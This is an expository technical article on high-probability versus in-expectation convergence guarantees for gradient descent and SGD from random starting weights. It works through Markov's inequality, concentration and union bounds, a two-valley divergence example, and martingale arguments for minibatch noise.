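# High-probability and in-expectation convergence guarantees for gradient descent from random starting weights

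## Gradient descent, random starting weights and where chance enters

Gradient descent is the usual method for training a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It starts from some choice of weights, then repeatedly measures how badly the network fits a set of examples, called the loss, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In practice the starting weights are random, so a theorem about whether training succeeds has to account for chance, usually in one of two ways. A high-probability bound guarantees that the final loss is below some level with probability at least 1 − δ, and an in-expectation bound guarantees that the final loss, averaged over the random draws, is below some level.

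### The network, the loss and the update

Take n training examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a target number yᵢ. A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r \max(0,\; w_r \cdot x).$$

Neuron r forms the weighted sum wᵣ·x, replaces it by zero if it is negative (this operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), and contributes the result with an output weight aᵣ. The number m is the width. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study exactly this network and measure its misfit by the squared error

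$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2.$$

This is the training loss. Many authors divide it by n, which changes its scale but not the weights that minimise it. The population risk is the same kind of error averaged over the distribution the examples come from, including inputs the network never sees in training.

Gradient descent repeats one update, here written for step k:

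$$W(k+1) = W(k) - \eta \, \nabla L(W(k)).$$

The factor η is the learning rate. It is also called the "step size", although the distance moved is η times the length of the gradient (Sutherland, 2025, *Optimization*, lecture notes). On a smooth loss with a small enough η, every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is exactly zero, in which case the weights never move again.

A point with zero gradient may be a global minimum, where the loss is at its lowest. It may also be a local minimum, where no nearby point has a lower loss but some distant point does, or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the outcome can depend on the starting point.

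Sutherland gives the example of a network with one weight, h(x) = max(0, wx), trained on a single point, x = 1 with target 1. The loss is (w − 1)² when w is positive and 1 when w is negative. With step size η = 0.1, a run that starts at w = 0.5 moves to 0.6, then 0.68, and its distance from the global minimum at w = 1 shrinks by a fifth at every step. A run that starts at w = −0.5 stays there with loss 1 because the gradient is zero. If the starting weight is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, training fails with probability one half.

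The same odds occur in a less artificial case. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, train a two-neuron ReLU network to reproduce a linear function. Two ReLU neurons can do this only if one output weight is positive and the other negative. In their experiments, the runs that got stuck were the ones whose output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time with a symmetric random draw.

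### Gaussian starting weights

Gaussian initialisation draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, but the variance differs between papers. Du and colleagues give the hidden weights variance 1, set each output weight to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and leave the output weights untrained in their main result. The factor 1/√m in front of the network keeps its output moderate, since a sum of m independent terms with random signs grows only like √m. Other papers put the scaling in the variance instead. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (2026) uses He initialisation, in which the variance is 2 divided by a layer size. Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, uses the related Xavier scheme and explains that it makes the squared output of every neuron average 1 over the random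 draw, whatever the input.

A network with random starting weights can still compute a fixed function at the start of training. In *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) draw half of the hidden neurons at random and give each one a copy with the opposite output sign, so the network initially outputs exactly zero. The initial error is therefore the same for every draw, but training is still random because the gradients depend on the draw.

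### Three sources of chance

One source of randomness is the initialisation. Another is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the full gradient at each step from a minibatch, a few randomly drawn examples. The training set is also random if it is sampled at random from a larger population. Practitioners add other sources, such as random alterations of the training images, but the convergence theorems rarely model these.

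Full-batch gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, so it has no minibatch draws. Its update is a fixed map Φ, determined by the training set, the loss and η. After k steps the weights are Φ applied k times to W(0), with no further random input, so two runs with the same data, loss and η can differ only if they start from different weights. The starting points from which training succeeds therefore form a fixed set, known in proofs as the good event, and the probability in the theorem is the chance that the initialisation lands in that set. In the one-weight example, the set is the positive half-line.

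Sometimes a formula gives the final weights in terms of the starting weights. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) contains one for full-batch gradient descent on a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The final weight vector is the starting vector projected onto the span of the data and rescaled to length one. With training points (1, 0) and (0, 1), a start at (0.3, 0.4) always ends at (0.6, 0.8).

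Treating full-batch gradient descent as deterministic is a mild idealisation. On real hardware, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) estimates that the resulting relative gradient errors add up to at most about 0.0003 over 3,000 steps of full-batch training, compared with about 5,500 for minibatch noise over 117,000 steps of SGD. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measure the effect in image generators trained with minibatches, which they score by the statistical distance between generated and real images. Across 24 training runs with every random seed fixed, the final weights differed by 5 to 6% of their norm, but the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.047. The standard deviation was 0.294 when only the initialisation varied and 0.221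 when only the order of the data varied.

The same experiment shows that initialisation and data order both matter, and language models behave similarly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each setting had only five runs, so the ranking of these figures means little. The effects of the two sources seem to overlap, since either one alone produces nearly as much spread as both together.

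### Reading the probability clause

The main theorem of Du and colleagues holds "with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialization". The training set is fixed and must contain no two parallel inputs. Gradient descent is full-batch, so the initialisation is the only source of randomness. The probability clause comes before "for k = 0, 1, 2, …", so with that probability the bound holds at every step of the run simultaneously. A bound that held with probability 1 − δ at each step separately would be weaker, because a different set of starting points could fail at each step.

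Tinaz and colleagues also give a single failure probability, but theirs covers unlucky training sets as well as unlucky starting weights. They draw the inputs from a Gaussian and fix the correct output signs in advance. The failure probability falls exponentially as the input dimension grows.

With SGD, mixed statements are common. The first theorem of Daniely has this shape:

$$\Pr_{W(0)}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\,\text{risk at step } t \,\big|\, W(0)\,\big] \le \text{benchmark} + \varepsilon \Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

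The benchmark is the lowest risk within a class of functions tied to the network's architecture, and t is some step of the run, not necessarily the last. If δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, at least 95% of starting draws are good. From a good draw, the risk averaged over all the example sequences that SGD might see is within 0.01 of the benchmark. A single run from a good draw can still do worse, and getting a probability for single runs requires a conversion step, which the next section covers. Nitanda and Suzuki prove a bound of the same mixed kind. In both papers, SGD draws fresh examples from the population at every step, so the minibatch draws and the sampling of the training set are the same source of chance.

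Another theorem by Daniely, for networks whose last layer also starts at random, guarantees success with probability at least 1/4 over the starting weights and the examples together. This is consistent with a quarter of starting points always succeeding, but also with every starting point succeeding on a quarter of the example sequences. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to redraw the weights or the data.

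*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee only in expectation. It bounds the expected training loss of a continuous-time version of gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, averaged over both the initialisation and the noise. The result therefore has no failure probability δ.

Some theorems hold for every possible draw of the starting weights. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) gives a guarantee for SGD from any starting weights, with a bound that loosens as those weights get larger. *A proof of convergence for gradient descent* (2021) covers networks that learn a constant function from a random but bounded start. If the learning rate is small enough, the loss tends to zero for every outcome of the draw, and so does its expectation.

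The assumptions are worth checking as well as the clause, because they may hold only with high probability even when this isn't stated. Tsipory and colleagues assume that a certain matrix built from the inputs has a positive smallest eigenvalue. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they can cite a proof that this eigenvalue has a good lower bound, but only with high probability over the data. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, make a comparable assumption about the network at its starting weights, which holds with high probability over the initialisation when the network is wide enough. Their convergence theorem is stated in expectation, so a reader who looked only at its conclusion would miss where the randomness of the starting weights matters.

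### Notation

From here on, δ is the failure probability, ε the accuracy (how far above its minimum the loss may remain), m the width and η the learning rate. All of these symbols vary across papers. Tinaz and colleagues write k for the width and μ for the step size, and Nitanda and Suzuki write M for the width. Daniely uses m for the batch size and r to set the width, and Oberweis and Cayci use m for how strongly convex the loss is.

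The Greek letters are even more confusing. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses δ in its limit on the step size, (2 − δ)/L, where it has nothing to do with probability. *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) gives a success probability of (1 − ε)/2, so a smaller ε raises the chance of success towards one half but does not make the answer more accurate.

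### Markov's inequality, concentration and the union bound

Nearly every proof in this area combines the same few facts about probability. One is Markov's inequality: a nonnegative quantity has probability at most δ of reaching or exceeding its mean divided by δ. If the final loss averages 0.01 over the starting draws, then at most 5% of draws end with a loss of 0.2 or more. The inequality requires only a nonnegative quantity and its mean, but the bound grows in proportion to 1/δ. Du and colleagues use it to bound the squared error before training starts. The mean of that error is of order n, so with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most of order n/δ, and the width their theorem requires also contains powers of 1/δ.

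Concentration inequalities give much tighter bounds than Markov's inequality when the quantity is an average of many independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard example, applies to N independent terms that each lie in an interval of length one. The probability that their average differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2exp(−2Nt²). For t = 0.1, the bound is 0.27 with 100 terms and about 4 in a billion with 1,000. Cutting the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% at the same t takes 496 terms instead of 265. Under Markov's inequality, the same cut would raise the guaranteed level a hundredfold.

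The Gram matrix of a network holds the inner products between the network's gradients at each pair of training examples, and the matrix's smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of training. In the wide network that Du and colleagues study, each entry of this matrix at the start of training is an average of this kind, taken over m independently drawn neurons.

A proof needs all the entries to be close to their expected values at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. With 100 training inputs of length one, the Gram matrix has 10,000 entries. At width 1,000, each is off by 0.1 or more with a chance of about 4 in a billion, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most about 4 in 100,000. The bound applies even though every entry depends on the same starting weights, because the events do not have to be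 independent. *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (2020) also uses the bound to combine several requirements, including successful training. Each may fail with probability at most δ/6, and all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

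## What a probability bound says and what an expectation bound says

Let Lₖ be the gap between the loss after k steps and the lowest possible loss. The gap is never negative, and it varies from run to run because the starting weights do. The two kinds of bound are

$$\text{high probability:}\quad \Pr(L_k \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta \qquad\qquad \text{in expectation:}\quad \mathbb{E}[L_k] \le \varepsilon.$$

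The probability bound limits the fraction of draws that miss the level ε, but not by how much they miss it. The expectation bound weights each draw by its loss, so even a one-in-a-million draw can violate it if the loss is large enough. Suppose one training procedure ends with a gap of 0.01 on 99% of draws and 100 on the other 1%, while a second always ends with a gap of 0.5. The first satisfies the probability bound with ε = δ = 0.01, but its mean gap is about 1.01, roughly twice that of the second. Sadiev (2026), in *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps*, writes the two forms side by side and says that they "answer different questions".

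### Limits as training goes on

Both bounds concern a stated number of steps. Other theorems describe what happens as k grows without limit, and they use several notions of convergence:

- Almost-sure convergence means that Lₖ tends to zero with probability 1.
- Convergence in probability means that, for every ε > 0, the chance that Lₖ exceeds ε tends to zero.
- Convergence in mean means that E[Lₖ] tends to zero.
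- Convergence with positive probability means that Lₖ tends to zero on some set of draws whose probability is above zero, possibly far below 1.

Almost-sure convergence and convergence in mean each imply convergence in probability, but there are no other implications among the three. To see that convergence in mean doesn't imply almost-sure convergence, suppose the gap at step k is 1 with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise, independently at each step. The mean is 1/k, which tends to zero, but almost every run returns to 1 infinitely often because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. For an example that converges almost surely but not in mean, suppose we draw a single number U uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start, and let the gap be k² as long as k is below 1/U and zero from then on. Every run reaches zero, but the mean at step k is k² × 1/k = k, which grows without bound.

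The jumping example needs fresh randomness at every step or a loss that can rise again. When full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss at every step, a run's loss stays below ε once it falls below ε, so convergence in probability implies almost-sure convergence.

The one-weight ReLU network from the previous section converges only with positive probability. For half of its starting points, the loss stays at 1, so the mean loss settles at 1/2.

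A theorem with a single fixed δ is also of this last kind. If it holds for all k and its bound shrinks to zero, it shows that training converges with probability at least 1 − δ. Convergence in probability requires the same network with the same learning rate to eventually satisfy the bound for every δ, not just one. Almost-sure convergence means that training converges with probability 1, but a proof of it need not give the number of steps required. Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026), in *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, note that earlier almost-sure rates for SGD are asymptotic and give no bound after finitely many steps.

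### From an expectation bound to a probability bound

Markov's inequality does this conversion with no further assumptions. If E[Lₖ] ≤ μ, then

$$\Pr\left(L_k < \frac{\mu}{\delta}\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If the mean gap is μ, at most a fraction δ of draws can have a gap of μ/δ or more, because a larger fraction would by itself push the mean above μ. No bound that uses only the mean can improve the factor 1/δ, because the gap could be μ/δ with probability δ and zero otherwise.

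To guarantee a gap below ε with probability 1 − δ, the mean must therefore be at most δε. How much extra training this takes depends on how fast the mean falls.

| Bound on the mean after k steps | Steps until the mean is at most ε | Steps until Markov's inequality gives ε with probability 1 − δ | Price of δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c/k | c/ε | c/(εδ) | 100 times as many steps |
| c/√k | (c/ε)² | (c/(εδ))² | 10,000 times as many steps |
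| c·exp(−ak) | ln(c/ε)/a | ln(c/ε)/a + ln(1/δ)/a | 4.6/a more steps |

Sadiev et al. and Galli et al. both describe the polynomial dependence on 1/δ as the usual drawback of this route. The table shows that this drawback is serious when the mean falls slowly and mild when it falls exponentially. Direct proofs for SGD often replace the polynomial dependence with a logarithmic one, under conditions that the next section examines.

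Knowing a higher moment, meaning the mean of a power of the gap, also lowers the price. Markov's inequality applied to Lₖ² gives

$$\Pr\left(L_k < \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L_k^2]/\delta}\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

so the cost falls from 1/δ to 1/√δ. The q-th power gives a cost of δ to the power −1/q.

The mixed bounds of Daniely, and of Nitanda and Suzuki, average only over the examples, so Markov's inequality is needed only for the examples. If the average risk is at most R with probability 1 − δ over the starting weights, then a single run has risk below R/δ′ with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, where δ′ is the failure probability allowed in Markov's inequality. With R = 0.01 and δ = δ′ = 0.05, the risk is below 0.2 in at least 90% of runs.

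In Daniely's theorem, R is the benchmark plus ε, and the division by δ′ applies to the whole sum. Dividing only ε would be valid only if the risk could never fall below the benchmark, but a network outside the benchmark's class of functions can have a lower risk.

### From a probability bound to an expectation bound

Here the difficulty is the bad draws. Splitting the mean into the contributions of good and bad draws gives

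$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le \varepsilon + \mathbb{E}[L_k \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{bad}}],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 on a bad draw and 0 on a good one. The probability bound says that bad draws are rare but leaves their losses unrestricted.

If the gap can never exceed some number B, the last term is at most δB, and

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le \varepsilon + \delta B.$$

A probability bound gives a useful expectation bound for the fraction of examples that a classifier gets wrong, because that fraction cannot exceed 1. If the error rate is at most 2% with probability 99%, the average error rate is at most 3%.

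The squared error has no such ceiling, so a proof needs a moment bound instead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta\,\mathbb{E}[L_k^2]}.$$

If the gap's second moment is 1, a failure probability of δ = 1% adds 0.1 to the bound on the mean, ten times what it adds when the gap is at most 1. To reduce this term to 0.01, δ must fall to 0.01%.

A natural way to bound the moments of the loss Lₖ is to compare it with the initial loss L₀. If no step raises the loss, whatever the starting weights, then Lₖ ≤ L₀, and Gaussian starting weights usually give L₀ finite moments of every order. But when the curvature of the loss grows with the size of the weights, a fixed learning rate that is safe for typical draws is too large for extreme ones, so the argument fails for extreme draws, which a moment bound must also cover.

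A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ does not limit the mean unless the gap also has a ceiling or a moment bound. If the gap is zero with probability 1 − δ and M otherwise, its mean is δM, which grows without limit as M does. The mean can even be infinite after one step of SGD, as in a known example discussed in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2026). The loss is x²/2, SGD starts at the minimum, x = 0, and the gradient noise has mean zero but infinite variance. After one step the weight is η times the noise, so the expected loss is infinite for every predetermined step size η > 0.

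Fatkhullin and colleagues call the example artificial and warn against concluding that SGD is useless under such noise. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, they prove that SGD converges when error is measured by the average of a lower power of the distance to the minimum. By Markov's inequality, a bound on that average also gives a probability bound.

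### One algorithm for every δ

There is another route from probability to expectation, which uses many values of δ at once. Suppose that one fixed training procedure satisfies Lₖ ≤ b(δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le \int_0^1 b(\delta)\,d\delta.$$

If the draws are sorted from worst to best, the draw a fraction δ of the way down the list has a gap of at most b(δ). The mean gap is the average over the whole list, so it is at most the integral of b(δ) from δ = 0 to 1. If b(δ) = C + A ln(1/δ), the integral is C + A, so the logarithmic term adds only a constant to the bound on the mean. If b(δ) = A/√δ, the integral is 2A, and if b(δ) = A/δ, it is infinite. Markov's inequality gives a bound of this last form, so integrating it cannot recover a bound on the mean.

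One of the theorems of Galli and colleagues allows the integration. It concerns SGD on convex losses that share a common minimiser, and its step size does not involve δ. Let S be the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change, and let D be the distance from the start to the minimiser. With step size 1/S, the average of the first k iterates has a gap of at most

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)\frac{S D^2}{k}$$

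with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ. Integrating gives a mean of at most (7/3)SD²/k.

In their theorem for noisier problems, the learning rate is the smaller of 1/(4S) and a quantity proportional to 1/√(k ln(3/δ)). Changing δ can therefore change the learning rate, and with it the algorithm and the distribution of Lₖ. The bounds for δ = 1% and δ = 0.1% may then apply to two different algorithms. Integrating over δ would combine the worst 0.1% of one with the next 0.9% of the other, which would not give the mean of either.

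"For every δ there is a learning rate that works" is weaker than "there is a learning rate that works for every δ". Width raises the same problem. Suppose a theorem requires width m ≥ 1,000/δ, a made-up condition simpler than those in the literature. A network with 100,000 neurons then has a guarantee for δ of 1% or more, but δ = 0.1% requires a network ten times as wide. The theorem doesn't limit the narrower network's loss on its worst 1% of draws, and those draws can account for most of the mean loss. The width required by Du and colleagues also grows as δ shrinks.

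Bandit problems show both orders of choice in a single algorithm. In these problems a player repeatedly picks one of K options with unknown payoffs between 0 and 1, and the regret after T rounds is the shortfall against always picking the best option. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, tune the algorithm Exp3.P in two ways. If one parameter depends on δ, the regret is at most

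$$5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. If no parameter depends on δ, the bound is

$$5.15\sqrt{TK\ln K} + \sqrt{\frac{TK}{\ln K}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

which grows faster as δ shrinks but holds for every δ at once. They integrate only this bound, and obtain an expected regret of at most 5.15√(TK ln K) + √(TK/ln K).

An algorithm tuned to δ can still have bounded expected loss if the user fixes one δ and the loss has an upper limit. For example, the regret of Exp3.P never exceeds T, so tuning it with δ = 1/T gives an expected regret of at most 5.15√(TK ln(KT)) + 1. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) uses a step size that does not depend on δ, but notes that tuning it to δ would improve the bound's dependence on δ.

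In at least one problem, δ must be chosen before the estimator. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) studies how to estimate the mean of a distribution from N samples when it may have rare extreme values. The target is an error of at most a constant times σ√((1 + ln(1/δ))/N) with probability 1 − δ, where σ is the standard deviation. If δ is known in advance, the "median of means" achieves this for every distribution with finite variance. This method splits the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, and the suitable number of blocks depends on δ. The paper proves that no single estimator achieves the target over any non-trivial range of δ for all these distributions, although one exists if the variance is known up to a constant factor.

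*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) gives a short version of the proof with Poisson distributions. The same data can be typical of one distribution and rare under another, and no single estimate can be accurate enough for both.

### A worked example with two valleys

The following example has one weight and no training data. It is an illustration of the difference between the bounds, and is not meant as a model of a real network. The loss is

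$$\ell(w) = \tfrac14 (w^2-1)^2,$$

which has two minima, at w = 1 and w = −1, and a local maximum of height 1/4 between them at w = 0. The starting weight comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the learning rate η is below 1. The gradient is w(w² − 1), so each update multiplies the weight by a factor that depends on its current size:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k\left(1 - \eta(w_k^2-1)\right).$$

If w² is greater than 1 + 2/η, the factor is below −1, so the weight changes sign and moves farther from zero. This makes the factor more negative, so the next jump is longer and the run diverges. If w² equals the threshold exactly, the factor is −1 and the weight switches sign forever at a constant loss of 1/η².

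*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) shows that, below the threshold, runs converge to one of the two minima for every η below 1, except from starts that lead exactly to 0. A run that begins at w = 0 stays there, and one that begins at w² = 1 + 1/η lands on 0 after one step. Some other starts reach 0 after more steps, but there are only countably many such starts in total, so a Gaussian draw hits one with probability zero.

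At η = 0.5 the threshold is w² = 5, or |w| ≈ 2.236. Two starts on either side of it behave as follows.

| Step | Weight, starting at 2.2 | Weight, starting at 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | −2.02 | −2.63 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −61.8 |
| 4 | 0.9995 | about 118,000 |

The failure probability is the chance that a standard Gaussian draw lies beyond the threshold. It falls very quickly as the learning rate shrinks.

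| Learning rate η | Runs diverge when \|w\| exceeds | Probability of divergence | Mean loss before training | Mean loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.32 | 0.09% | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 4.58 | 0.0005% | 0.5 | 0.13 |

At η = 0.1, the first step lowers the mean loss, but the second raises it to about 95. Nearly all of that mean comes from starting weights with |w| above 5.5, which occur about once in 26 million draws.

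The mean tends to infinity for every fixed η. Consider only the starts with w² > 1 + 4/η. For these the factor is greater than 3 in size, and it grows with each step, so w² increases at least ninefold every time. If p is the probability of such a start, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(w_k)] \ge \frac{p}{4}\,(9^k-1)^2.$$

The number p may be tiny, but it does not depend on k, while the other factor grows without limit.

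The example still has a strong high-probability guarantee. A standard Gaussian exceeds t in size with probability at most exp(−t²/2), so training diverges with probability at most exp(−1/η − 1/2). For any δ below 1/e (about 37%), setting η = 1/ln(1/δ) therefore makes training converge with probability at least 1 − δ. An η of about 0.22 is enough for a failure probability of 1%, and about 0.07 is enough for one in a million. In this guarantee, η is chosen after δ and depends on it. Any fixed η leaves a positive probability of failure, and no choice of η keeps the mean bounded.

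Truncating the initialisation repairs this. Suppose the user redraws the starting weight whenever |w| exceeds 3, which happens on 0.27% of draws. For every η below 1/4 the threshold is now out of reach, because 1 + 2/η is greater than 9. Hofmann also proves that below the threshold no step raises the loss if η is at most about 0.828. The loss therefore never exceeds its largest possible starting value, (9 − 1)²/4 = 16, and the conversion for bounded losses applies:

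$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(w_k)] \le \varepsilon + 16\,\Pr(\ell(w_k) > \varepsilon).$$

Almost every run converges, so the probability on the right tends to zero for each ε, and hence the mean does too. The slow runs are mostly those that start very close to the local maximum at 0, where each step multiplies the weight by only about 1 + η.

Truncation removes 0.27% of the draws, and the mean then tends to zero instead of infinity. But the cut-off must be small enough for the learning rate. With |w| limited to 3 and η = 0.5, starts with |w| between 2.24 and 3 would still diverge.

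The threshold is not a peculiarity of a single weight. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) analyses a model with two weight vectors u and v whose inner product should equal a target y > 0. When ηy is below 1, gradient descent converges from almost every start that satisfies

$$\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2+\sqrt{(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)^2-16y\,(u\cdot v-y)} < \frac{8}{\eta},$$

and from almost none with the left side above 8/η. With u and v equal to the same single number w and y = 1, the boundary is again w² = 1 + 2/η. A Gaussian start lies outside the region with positive probability for every fixed η.

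### Training once and averaging many runs

Someone who can train only once usually needs the probability bound. At η = 0.2 in the two-valley example, the run converges with probability 99.9%, even though the limit of the mean is infinite. Galli and colleagues motivate their work with the case of a single, possibly expensive run. If only an expectation bound is available, Markov's inequality turns it into a weaker guarantee for the single run. The mean matters directly only if the harm from a failed run grows in proportion to its loss. Someone who can restart training and keep the best run needs only a modest chance of success per run.

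The expectation bound also applies to the average loss over N independent runs, because the average has the same mean as a single run. If the variance is finite, the average gets closer to that mean as N grows. A probability bound is less useful for the average, because the union bound guarantees only that all N runs are good with probability at least 1 − Nδ, which is near zero once N is close to 1/δ. At η = 0.2, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs diverges is about 60%. One diverging run is enough to ruin the average, though it would hardly change the median.

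At η = 0.1, the same experiment would be misleading in the opposite way. The chance that any of 1,000 runs diverges is about 0.5%, so the average loss would almost certainly fall towards zero while the expected loss tends to infinity. A low average loss over many random seeds is therefore weak evidence that the expected loss is small, unless something rules out rare, enormous losses.

Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2011), in *Divergence of the multilevel Monte Carlo Euler method*, analyse this effect in numerical simulation. Their main example applies N equal steps of Euler's method to dX/dt = −X⁵, from a standard Gaussian start up to time T. This is gradient descent on the loss x⁶/6 with η = T/N. The iterates grow double-exponentially when the fourth power of the starting value exceeds 2N/T. The probability of such a start falls faster than any power of 1/N, but the iterates grow so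 fast that the mean of the squared result still tends to infinity. The average over N² simulated runs nevertheless converges to the correct answer with probability 1, because for large N these starts are too rare to appear among the runs. *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (2009) had already proved both that second moments diverge and that averages converge for equations with random noise.

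The multilevel Monte Carlo method takes less computation to average but loses this protection. It does most of its runs with a few large steps and corrects the result with a smaller number of finer runs. Large steps make bad starts more common, and Hutzenthaler and colleagues prove that in their example the error of the multilevel average tends to infinity with probability 1. To fix this, they keep the starting distribution and divide each step by 1 plus its length, so that no step without noise can be longer than 1. With this "tamed" step, the multilevel average converges.

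## The two kinds of bound compared when only the minibatches are random

In the two-valley example, all the randomness came from the starting weight. Theorems about SGD usually assume instead that the starting weights are fixed and the only randomness is in which examples SGD draws. For some of these problems, a probability bound and an expectation bound hold under the same assumptions, so any difference between them comes only from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability rather than on average. Most of the theorems also assume a convex loss, which removes the risk of starting in a bad valley.

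### What the noise does in one step

Let wⱼ be the weights after j steps and Lⱼ their gap. SGD's gradient estimate at each step equals the true gradient plus noise eⱼ. Because SGD draws a fresh example each time, the noise has mean zero whatever happened earlier in the run.

Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2026), in *High-Probability Convergence of SGD via Batched Updates*, write out the effect of one step on the gap. If S is the smoothness constant and η is at most 1/(2S), then

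$$L_{j+1} \le L_j - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L(w_j)\|^2 - \eta\,\nabla L(w_j)\cdot e_j + S\eta^2\|e_j\|^2.$$

The squared-gradient term is the progress. The last term contains η², so it is small when η is small. The cross term, which multiplies the gradient by the noise, can have either sign and is only proportional to η.

In expectation the cross term vanishes, since eⱼ has mean zero given wⱼ. On a strongly convex loss, the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the gap for some μ > 0. If σ² bounds the mean squared noise, this leaves

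$$\mathbb{E}[L_{j+1}] \le (1-\eta\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[L_j] + S\eta^2\sigma^2.$$

The bound on the mean gap falls exponentially towards a floor of ηSσ²/μ, and a smaller learning rate lowers the floor.

For a single run, the cross term remains. A simple approach is to use its worst-case bound at every step, (η/4)‖∇L(wⱼ)‖² + η‖eⱼ‖², and let the progress term absorb the first part. But the noise then enters in proportion to η instead of η². Even when the noise has tails as light as a Gaussian's, the floor after k steps is of order σ² ln(k/δ)/μ, which does not depend on η, so no learning rate makes the guarantee useful. This argument treats the noise as if it raised the loss at every step, when in reality its effects largely cancel across steps.

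To take advantage of the cancellation, a proof has to add up the cross terms over the whole run. Their running total is a martingale, which is a sequence whose next value, given everything so far, equals its present value on average. A gambler's winnings from fair bets are the standard example. The stakes may depend on earlier results, just as the cross term depends on the current weights, so the terms are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends it to this case. If no term is larger than c in size, the total after k steps exceeds

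$$c\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

with probability at most δ. After 10,000 fair one-dollar bets, for instance, the chance of being more than $304 ahead is at most 1%.

The inequality requires the bound c, but the cross term contains the gradient, which on a quadratic loss grows without limit as the weights move away from the minimum. Zhu and colleagues point out that many earlier proofs assumed bounded gradients or confined the weights to a bounded region. The expectation proof above has the advantage of needing neither assumption.

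### When one set of weights fits every example

Galli and colleagues avoid the extra assumptions for a class of problems that they call the interpolation regime. These are the convex losses with a common minimiser from the previous section. Here w* is that minimiser, and S is the smoothness constant of the loss on each example. For η up to 1/S, every step then satisfies

$$\|w_{j+1}-w^*\|^2 \le \|w_j-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\ell_j,$$

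where ℓⱼ ≥ 0 is the gap on the example that SGD has just drawn, measured before the step. This holds for every possible draw, so the weights never move farther from w* than their initial distance D. Adding up k steps with η = 1/S also gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\ell_j \le \frac{SD^2}{2k},$$

again for every sequence of examples.

The remaining step is to go from ℓⱼ, the gap on one random example, to Lⱼ, the average gap over all examples. SGD draws the example after wⱼ is fixed, so the mean of ℓⱼ given the past is Lⱼ. Taking expectations and using convexity then gives the expectation bound: the average of the first k sets of weights has a mean gap of at most SD²/(2k).

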